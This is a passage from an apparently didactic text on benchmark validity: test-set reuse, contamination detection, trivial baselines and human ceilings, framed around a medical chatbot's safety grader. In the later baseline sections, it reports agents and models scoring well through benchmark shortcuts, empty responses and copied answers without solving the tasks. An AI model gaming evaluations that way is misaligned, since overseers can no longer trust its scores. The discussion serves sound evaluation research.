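These limits are cautious because they hold whatever the true accuracy is. An ordinary 95% interval around the grader's 94% accuracy is only about 1.5 points either side. The limit also grows slowly with the number of versions compared, and even 10,000 versions don't double it. A test set can therefore stay reliable through many comparisons, provided that people write down every version before they see any scores.

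People usually look at a score, change something and try again, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit to the same hidden test set and see their score each time.

Adaptive reuse can turn random guesses into a good score. Suppose someone can't read the 1,000 answers but can submit lists of guesses about which are unsafe and learn each list's accuracy. They submit 100 lists of coin flips, and about half score above 50% by luck. They reverse every guess in the other lists, then take a majority vote of all 100 lists on each answer. The resulting list scores about 60% on the test, because each score reveals a little about the labels and the vote combines that information. With 1,000 lists, the vote would score about 79%. The same method still has no better than a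 50% chance of being right about any new answer.

The formula fails here because the last list was not fixed in advance. Each of the 100 scores could have come out above or below 50%, so the last list could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰ lists. Replacing k with 2¹⁰⁰ raises the limit from 6.4 points to 19 points. More generally, the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the possible error grows with √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) gives this as the worst-case rate for yes-or-no problems.

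Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to limit the damage from reusing held-out data. Analysts can query the held-out data only through a program, which compares each new version's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out labels. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy replies, but analysts who are not overfitting use few of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that methods of this kind allow quadratically more questions than ordinary reuse in the worst case. But they need a lot of data. Noise strong enough to hide individual labels would probably obscure a recall figure based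 on 50 answers.

### Why reuse did less harm than expected

The evidence suggests that test-set reuse did much less harm to the popular benchmarks of the 2010s than the worst-case calculation implies. Thousands of researchers tuned their models on the same public test sets, which in the worst case would have made the benchmarks useless.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see their scores on one test set throughout a competition, and the organisers used a second set only once, to decide the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

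Other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The pattern of the drops suggests that years of tuning to the old test were not the cause. If they had been, the newest models, whose designers had the longest to adapt to the old test, should have kept the least of their advantage over older models. Instead, each gain on the old test went with a larger gain on the new one.

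This resilience has several explanations. Competing models tend to get the same items right and wrong, so testing 100 models gives far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* develops this argument. It also cites Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, who showed that reuse does less harm when analysts check only whether a model beats the previous best and ignore the models that don't. Feldman and Hardt found that the worst-case error from reuse shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, up to a limit. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but the company's grader chooses between only two, so it doesn't get this protection.

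Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, discusses the record in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test sets away and made progress anyway. Hardt mainly finds that model rankings replicate even though scores do not. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. It also holds on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size.

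This is reassuring for a researcher choosing between two designs, but much less so for the company, which has to know whether its grader misses one unsafe answer in five or one in three. It also applies less well to language models. ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same images, but nobody outside a language model's developer knows what it was trained on. A weaker model may score higher because more of its training data was relevant to the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, presents benchmarks as broken but fixable.

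One of Hardt's proposed fixes is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each model on the same data for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings from different benchmarks, which had contradicted each other, then agreed much more closely. But this method measures a model's potential after extra training, while a patient uses the chatbot as it is. An outside tester also often can't fine-tune a commercial model.

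### Looking for contamination

Exposure to test items does not always raise a score by much. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of models on text containing different numbers of copies of the test set from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, improving sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. Adding more fresh text reduced the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise found that the effect of benchmark questions appearing four times in the training data shrank as training went on. Evaluators therefore need to find out whether a model has seen a test and, if so, how much that raised its score.

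Developers can search their training data for text that matches test items. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), such checks flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks for GPT-3 in 2020, and more than 16% of the exam benchmark MMLU for Llama 2 in 2023. A match shows exposure, but a search for exact text can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for signs of memorization in the models' output.

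OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in the same 2026 study that found the benchmark's faulty tests. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and the versions of Django in which it might have first appeared.

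OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and correct fix, and 15 turns to find a prompt that would bring out details the prompt did not contain. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. Gemini reproduced details of one task's problem and fix, including the exact line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code of another fix from a fragment of the description. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word.

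The Gemini reply is very hard to explain without exposure to the task or its published fix. The Claude reply is weaker evidence because it quoted lines that the fix deleted, which the model could have learned from older copies of the software. OpenAI published selected examples but no overall rate, so its probe shows that all three models had memorized something, but not how many points this added to their scores. A model's failure to recall a task would do little to prove that the task was unseen, since a different prompt might have succeeded.

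In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models recalled tasks. Experts revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece and judged whether its replies contained specific details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but models could recall parts of the actual fix or tests on far fewer, just over 18% for at least one model. The weaker signs include naming the file that needs changing, which someone who knows Django well can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. Some of the apparent recall is therefore probably inference.

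Qin and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted a leak only if a model then wrote out a different test item in full, with its options and correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval, 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA and 80% of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. It kept the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

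This is about as close as an outsider can get to proving exposure. Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item wrong, which cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. That adjustment also removes credit for items the model might have solved without the leak. ERNIE's adjusted score on GSM8K, for instance, is only 17%, which surely understates its arithmetic. So the original lead can't be trusted, but the new ranking doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest model. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that finding no matches doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the test.

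Copying can also show up in a model's ordinary work. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole programs whose original code is public, and measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occur in the original. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one, while eight other models never exceeded 50%. High overlap is good evidence that a model remembered the original, but low overlap is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports low overlap between models' successful changes and the reference solutions, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination.

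### Changing the questions

Evaluators can measure the effect on scores more directly by giving a model new questions of the same kind. In the best-known example, from 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The comparison requires the new problems to be exactly as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure, as the ImageNet researchers found.

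Chen and colleagues avoided much of that problem by disguising existing tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it does. Together, these changes lowered the scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the reports made almost no difference. The models also took extra steps, most of them to find their way around the code.

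A disguise could also make a task harder for a model that has memorised nothing. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that developers had created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. This control is useful but small, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant losing only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide that. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model memorised the fixes or merely knows Django's code well. A programmer who works on Django might want an assistant to have that knowledge of the code.

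Newer results point the same way, with similar limits. Qin and colleagues repeated a comparison between 89 coding tasks and versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, however. Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides more specific evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so a human still needs to check them.

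*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to a model and stages of training. If a model reproduces a test item word for word when the item wasn't in its prompt, that is strong evidence of exposure. A lower score on well-matched new items is good evidence that the old score was inflated. Finding no match or no drop is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked.

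### Keeping the test unseen

It is therefore better to keep test questions out of training data than to try to detect them afterwards. One easy precaution is a canary string, a unique random code that benchmark authors put in every file. Developers can then remove any document containing the code from their training data, and testers can check whether a model can complete the code. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that authors protect their files with passwords. Both measures depend on cooperation. Someone who copies the questions onto a forum will probably leave out the code, and the filter will then miss the questions.

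We depend less on good faith when items are dated, since a model can't have trained on a problem written after its release. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep adding recent bug reports for this reason. But some items become too old each time a new model is released, and Chen and colleagues note that these collections are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. Scores on them are also hard to compare with scores on older benchmarks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 recent tasks, but we can't tell from these two scores how much of the gap is due to memory and how much to harder tasks.

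Evaluators can also ask experts to write new items privately. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a test of professional work, and describes the approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Items that nobody ever publishes are safer still, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers, where the developer may keep them. Outsiders also can't audit private labels, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench show how much such audits can find. *Measuring what Matters* suggests a compromise, which is to hold back part of a benchmark for continuing evaluation. If a model does much better on the public part than on a reserve drawn from the same source, contamination is a likely reason.

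The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to put a neutral party in charge of private data through its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme launched in July (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a sequestered environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Sequestering the data can make a score accurate for the test, but it can't make three tests representative of a model's other uses.

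When a public benchmark has leaked, developers can leave out the suspicious items. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged problems from its headline results. This helps, but any memorised problems that the screening misses can still inflate the score.

The company is in a better position than most benchmark developers because its patients' questions were never public. The main risk is that its own engineers will tune the grader to the test data. Once they have fixed the grader's instructions and threshold, the clinicians should label a new batch of answers, including some about medicines that do not appear in the tuning set. Someone outside the engineering team should keep the labels and record each time anyone uses them. If the engineers change the grader in response to a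 result, that batch becomes tuning data and the clinicians have to label another.

### Private tests and saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that they could no longer reliably separate the best models. The 56 public and 4 private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, which seems to count against private tests.

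To measure saturation, the study divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7.

This index concerns how long a benchmark remains useful for ranking models, not whether the models have seen it. A private test can saturate because the leading models have all genuinely learned to do the task, while a leaked test can stay unsaturated if only one model has memorised it. ERNIE's original average, for example, was about 5 points above the next model's, so the leak made the scores look more spread out. Secrecy may therefore still prevent contamination even though the study didn't find that it protects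 against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues treat contamination as a well-documented risk. With only four private benchmarks, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of secrecy on saturation.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the method. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items, so 1,000 items count as about 32. If the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.75, which counts as saturated. With all 1,000 items counted, the index is about 0.0001, and the two models are easily told apart. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of items, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

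## Trivial baselines: the score without the ability

The company's grader agrees with the clinicians on 94% of the 1,000 original answers. A program that never flags anything would agree with them on 95%, because 950 of the answers are safe. That program has no medical knowledge and would let all 50 unsafe answers through.

A trivial baseline is the score of a strategy that lacks the ability being tested. Only a score above that baseline can be evidence of the ability. Accuracy is a poor metric when 95% of the cases have the same label, because the silent program is then 95% accurate. The grader's 94% accuracy is therefore no evidence that it can recognise dangerous advice. Its 80% recall is better evidence, since the silent program's recall is zero.

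### Strategies that ignore the input

The silent program is a majority-class baseline, which gives every item the most common label. Other strategies that don't use the answers do well on other metrics. The table below includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
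| The company's grader | 94% | 80% | 5.3% | 44% | 57% |
| Flag nothing | 95% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Flag everything | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Flag 90 answers at random (average) | 87% | 9% | 9% | 5% | 6.4% |

A program that ignores the answers can beat the grader on accuracy, recall or false-positive rate, but not on all three at once. Youden's J, which accounts for both kinds of error, is 0 for all the trivial strategies and 0.75 for the grader.

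The baseline has to suit the metric. *MoVa* (2025), a study of models that detect moral values in text, compares its F1 scores with that of a random classifier that labels items positive as often as they really are positive. This classifier's F1 equals the share of positive items, 19%. A classifier that labels every item positive would have an F1 of 32% on the same data, so the random one is too easy to beat. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) gives a general method for finding the best classifier that ignores its input. For metrics that don't depend on the order of the items, you only need to try each possible number of positive labels, assign them at random, and keep the number with the best average score.

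Random guessing also involves luck, which matters when people try many versions of a system and report the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should have to beat the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right, then the probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ. The expected score of the best guesser is therefore:

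expected best score = (1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

On 100 yes-or-no questions, one random guesser averages 50%, and the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts in each of 288 experiments with small, compressed language models. The best prompt beat a single random guesser in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the best random guesser. The company's engineers have the same problem with their 20 versions of the grader's instructions. If 20 random graders each flagged 90 answers, they would catch an average of 4.5 of the 50 unsafe ones, but the luckiest would typically catch about 8.

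Some published methods do worse than chance. *Worse than Random* (2026) compared methods for choosing which variables in a dataset to keep with many random selections. One well-known method, Variance Score, did worse than random selection on all seven image datasets when judged by how well the chosen variables matched the true categories. Comparing it only with other published methods could easily have hidden this.

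### Hiding part of the question

A partial-input test hides the part of each item that the tested ability requires and measures how well a model does with the rest. The classic example is from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It got about 67% right on SNLI, a leading dataset, where guessing gives about 33%. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues to the answer, such as using "nobody" or "sleeping" in contradictions.

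Models can also score well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. Nishant Balepur and colleagues (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three datasets, and the models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, by up to 33 points. Carelessly written options may explain some of this, but the models could also sometimes work out the missing question from the options, which takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A high score on partial input therefore doesn't always come from a trivial strategy.

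Researchers now apply the same idea to agents, AI systems that act through software such as a web browser. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents take part in ten online psychology experiments, then repeated four of them without screenshots, leaving the agents only the text and controls of each page. Overall scores fell by 31% to 53%, so the agents evidently used the images, but they kept about half or more of their scores without them. Part of the remaining score was credit for finishing the experiment, which doesn't require images.

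The company could run its grader on the chatbot's answers without the patients' questions. If the grader still caught 38 of the 50 unsafe answers, its 80% recall would be good evidence that it can spot advice that is dangerous for anyone, but weak evidence that it can tell whether advice suits a particular patient.

### Agents that do nothing

Fernandez and colleagues also ran an agent with no language model, which pressed a random valid key whenever the experiment required a response. It completed all 100 sessions, for a completion score of 1.0, while the best of four language models scored 0.936. Completing a session is therefore not evidence of ability. A separate score for whether the data showed patterns typical of human behaviour was more informative. The random agent scored 0.18, and the language models averaged 0.49 in sessions with enough data to judge.

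An agent that does nothing can earn an even more misleading score. In tau-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of them, so it scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, which scored 35%.

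A second trivial agent, which copied out the contents of the database, scored 40%. According to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository for the study, both agents keep these scores no matter how many times in a row the benchmark requires them to succeed. A real agent is less consistent and would usually score lower as more consecutive successes are required, so the trivial agents' lead would grow.

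The impossible tasks are still useful because an agent that fails one has probably changed a booking it should have left alone. But passing one is not evidence that the agent understood the rules. Safety metrics for the company's chatbot have the same weakness. A chatbot that answered every question with "Please ask your pharmacist" would give no unsafe answers, but it wouldn't help anyone. The company therefore needs to report how often its chatbot gives useful answers as well as unsafe ones.

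### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues divide the faults in such benchmarks into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. A task lacks it if the answer is in a folder the agent can open. Outcome validity means that the scoring program records a pass if and only if the agent succeeded, so a coding task whose tests accept a wrong fix does not have it.

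It is hard to tell whether the do-nothing agent reveals a flaw in the task or in the scoring. The study's introduction treats it as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing the airline's rules. But the companion website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives tau-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Which classification is right depends on what counts as success. If success means only an unchanged booking, the scoring is right and the task is too easy. If the agent must also explain the refusal to the customer, the task is fine, but the scoring fails to check the explanation. The second reading suggests a better remedy, which is to keep the task and add that check.

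The study turned both ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, a model grader accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A". An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them.

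The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. The scoring program had counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Another fault let agents pass without going through the website. The researchers noticed it because agents kept passing in trial runs. Fixing these and other problems reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

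Trivial baselines only expose scores that are too high. In OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points, and running a do-nothing agent would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators need a reference solution, or a person who can do the task, to find tasks that nobody can pass.

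### Silence after the patch

UIUC Kang Lab later released a patch that stopped the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on tau-bench. But empty responses still affected scores in 2026, for a different reason. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, that tau-bench treated empty responses and malformed commands as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the fault persisted.

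This rule greatly favoured models that often produced empty or malformed outputs. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of 11 models. When Yano and colleagues counted these outputs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, the lowest of the 11. The strongest models rarely produced such outputs, so their scores changed little.

Testing a do-nothing agent would have revealed the problem with this rule, because the benchmark would have thrown out all of the agent's attempts and left it with no score. The simplest protection is to score missing work as if the agent had submitted a trivial answer. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can build cheap tools for labelling data, replaces each missing prediction with an uninformative answer, such as a random label or a confidence of 0.5, so an agent that delivers nothing gets the same score as one that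 guesses.

Evaluators should also repeat the test whenever a benchmark changes. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later release, tau³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, so the original 38% can't serve as its baseline.

### Simple statistical models

Some trivial strategies use the data but lack the understanding that people credit to an AI system. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used such strategies to test whether language models can stand in for people in surveys. Their data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. They gave 37 language models details about a sample of 100 of these employees, such as age, education and job role, and asked each model to answer as each person would. They then scored how similar the models' answers were to the human data on a scale from 0 to 1, combining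 several comparisons, including how often people chose each answer and how answers to different questions were related.

The study compared the models with five statistical baselines. The simplest, the marginal baseline, answers each question by picking an option at random, in proportion to how often people chose it. A more demanding one, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between questions, and neither of these two baselines uses a language model.

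| Source of the answers | Similarity to the human data |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.886 |
| Gaussian copula, fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 |
| Best of 37 language models | 0.814 |
| Marginal baseline | 0.444 |

The copula did at least as well as the best language model, with no information about what any question meant. The model would have looked impressive if the marginal baseline had been the only comparison. Even the marginal baseline matched the frequencies of human answers almost perfectly, getting 0.997 on that part of the score, while the best language model got 0.90. Realistic answer frequencies are therefore no evidence that a model understands the people it imitates.

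The copula had an advantage because it used the real answers of 163 people, while the language models were given none in the main experiment. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also built a version that used the employees' personal details. Adding these made almost no difference to the copula's score, and that version also used human answers. The comparison is most relevant to a researcher who already has some survey data and could fit a copula instead. A researcher with no data can't fit one, but might still get a useful first guess from a language model. The order of the top two also depends on how the score weights its parts. With more weight on differences between groups and on one causal pathway, the best language model led 0.80 to 0.70.

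### Shuffled labels and random weights

For some metrics, nobody knows in advance what score chance would produce. A permutation test estimates it by breaking the link the metric is supposed to detect. The company could randomly reassign the panel's verdicts among its 1,000 answers, score the grader's flags against them, and repeat this several hundred times. On average, the 90 flags would fall on 4 or 5 of the 50 answers now labelled unsafe, and almost never on more than 12. The grader actually caught 40 of the 50 unsafe answers, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

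Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė needed such a test for Tucker's φ, which measures whether questions form the same groups in two sets of answers, with 1 as a perfect match. To find the chance level, they shuffled the questions in each model's results 500 times. The language models averaged 0.859 on a questionnaire about engagement at work, where the shuffled results averaged 0.764. They averaged 0.828 on one about job performance, where the shuffled results averaged only 0.365, so the lower score was much stronger evidence of a match. All 30 models with usable results on performance passed the test, but 10 of the 37 models tested on engagement did no better than could be expected by chance.

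Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face the same problem. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) measures how neatly a network groups examples of the same category. With randomly assigned labels, the score was about 25% for four categories, 5% for 20 and 0.13% for 1,000. A score of 30% would be barely above chance with four categories but far above it with 1,000.

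Another check is to replace a trained network with one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are random. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this on methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relies on. Some popular methods produced almost the same pictures after the weights were randomised, so the pictures were weak evidence of what the network had learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Features from random networks received interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. A high score may therefore reflect patterns in the text or the method itself, and researchers need to compare it with a random network's score before attributing it to training.

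### How strong should the baseline be?

A weak baseline can make a failure look like progress. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked agents to estimate the redshift of galaxies, a measure related to their distance, by finding and running a published specialist model. The metric was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average redshift, and negative for anything worse. The specialist model scored 0.753, and the agents' underlying language model, working alone, scored −2.701. The agents averaged −0.109. Measured from the language model's score, they closed 75% of the gap to the specialist:

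(−0.109 + 2.701) / (0.753 + 2.701) = 0.75

But they would have scored higher on average by giving every galaxy the same redshift. A few very bad runs can lower an average R² a lot, so individual results are more informative. Wiedmann and colleagues report that 53.8% of completed runs failed to beat the trivial score by the required margin of 0.25.

The strongest known shortcut may score far higher than doing nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated system to look for such shortcuts in ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's agent scored 100% on six of the eight, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, also without solving any tasks.

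If a strategy without the ability can score 100%, no score alone can be evidence of the ability. Some published results on these benchmarks may still be useful, because evaluators can also look at how an agent got its score. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, although it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers. Removing those would leave roughly 61%, still far above what a do-nothing agent could achieve. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes a preventive version of this check. People and language models read the records of trial runs before a task enters the benchmark, and the task goes back for redesign if an agent has found an unintended shortcut. Such reviews can miss shortcuts, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that automatic detectors are unreliable, so removing known shortcuts is better than relying on catching their use.

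In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing scores with the strongest low-skill strategy instead of the simplest one. They design job-skills tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. The simplest strategy is to paste the task into the assistant and submit its reply. But a candidate could also paste the task in pieces, or pass on each new message as it arrives, without using any more skill. The baseline is the highest pass rate among all such strategies.

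Their model assumes that people who can do a task pass it and that everyone else uses the best cheap strategy. If F is the probability that a person can do the task and c is the floor, then:

probability of passing = F + (1 − F) × c

A high floor makes each pass less informative. For someone with an even chance of being able to do the task, an item with floor c provides (1 − c) / (1 + c) times as much information as one with no floor. At a floor of 50% this is one third, so a test would need three times as many items for the same precision.

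In their trials, the choice of baseline made a large difference. Ten of 16 test items were acceptable against the plain copying strategy, but only three of those were still acceptable against every stronger strategy the researchers could construct. Three more were acceptable only if the candidate pasted the task once. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single AI model and simulated candidates, usually with five or ten runs per condition. The researchers' institute is also developing the test commercially. The direction of the result is not in doubt, however, since adding strategies to a comparison can only raise the floor or leave it unchanged.

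A baseline can also be too strong, if it includes some of the ability being tested. Peh and colleagues therefore count only strategies that take limited effort and skill. A candidate who reads the materials closely and corrects the assistant's mistakes is using the skill that the test measures, so that strategy doesn't count. The company has to make a similar judgement. Flagging the 90 longest answers clearly involves no medical judgement, and it is a fair comparison because the grader also raises 90 flags. A list of dangerous drug combinations is harder to classify, because a pharmacist's knowledge went into it. If the company claims that its grader can reason about medicine, it is reasonable to require the grader to beat the list only on combinations that the list doesn't contain. The list is a fair baseline in every case if the claim is that the grader is worth paying for.

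### The shortcut nobody tried

An evaluator can test only a finite number of strategies, and an untried shortcut might beat them all. The highest score among them is therefore a lower limit on what a system could achieve without the ability. In 2019, Shi Feng, Eric Wallace and Jordan Boyd-Graber found shortcuts remaining in the "hard" subset of SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Researchers had set aside that subset because a classifier could not solve it from the second sentence alone, but adding a few trivial patterns from the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of it.

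Better systems make this problem worse. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) argues that stronger agents may find opportunities that did not matter when developers built a benchmark, so its validity can decline even if nobody changes it. Baselines from two years ago may therefore be too weak for current agents. Peh and colleagues likewise want evaluators to measure the floor again whenever the model changes, and to treat each untried strategy as a threat to validity.

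A score must therefore beat the baselines to count as evidence of ability, but beating them is never enough. Critics could use this to dismiss any result by suggesting an unknown shortcut. It is fairer to ask them to name a strategy that evaluators can run. Each strategy that fails to match the score rules out one alternative explanation, much as Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to check rival interpretations of a psychological test against evidence.

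Evaluators can sometimes rule out a class of shortcuts by changing the task. In some of the job-skills tests, essential information arrives only after the candidate has started work. A candidate who pastes the initial task into an assistant and submits its reply must fail, however good the assistant is, because the reply can't include the later information. A candidate could still forward each new message to the assistant, so evaluators have to test that strategy with the current model.

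## Human performance and the ceiling on a score

The company's grader beats strategies that involve no medical judgement, but it could still be much worse than a person. Suppose a clinician from outside the panel reads the same 1,000 answers without seeing the panel's verdicts or the grader's flags. The clinician finds 45 of the 50 unsafe answers and raises 19 false alarms.

| | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
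|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's grader | 94.0% | 80% | 5.3% | 44% |
| Outside clinician | 97.6% | 90% | 2.0% | 70% |

The clinician does better on all four metrics, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The gap between 19 and 50 false alarms is too large to attribute to chance. The gap in recall comes from only five answers. Even if the clinician caught all 40 that the grader caught and five more, a standard significance test would give p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

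### What "human level" can mean

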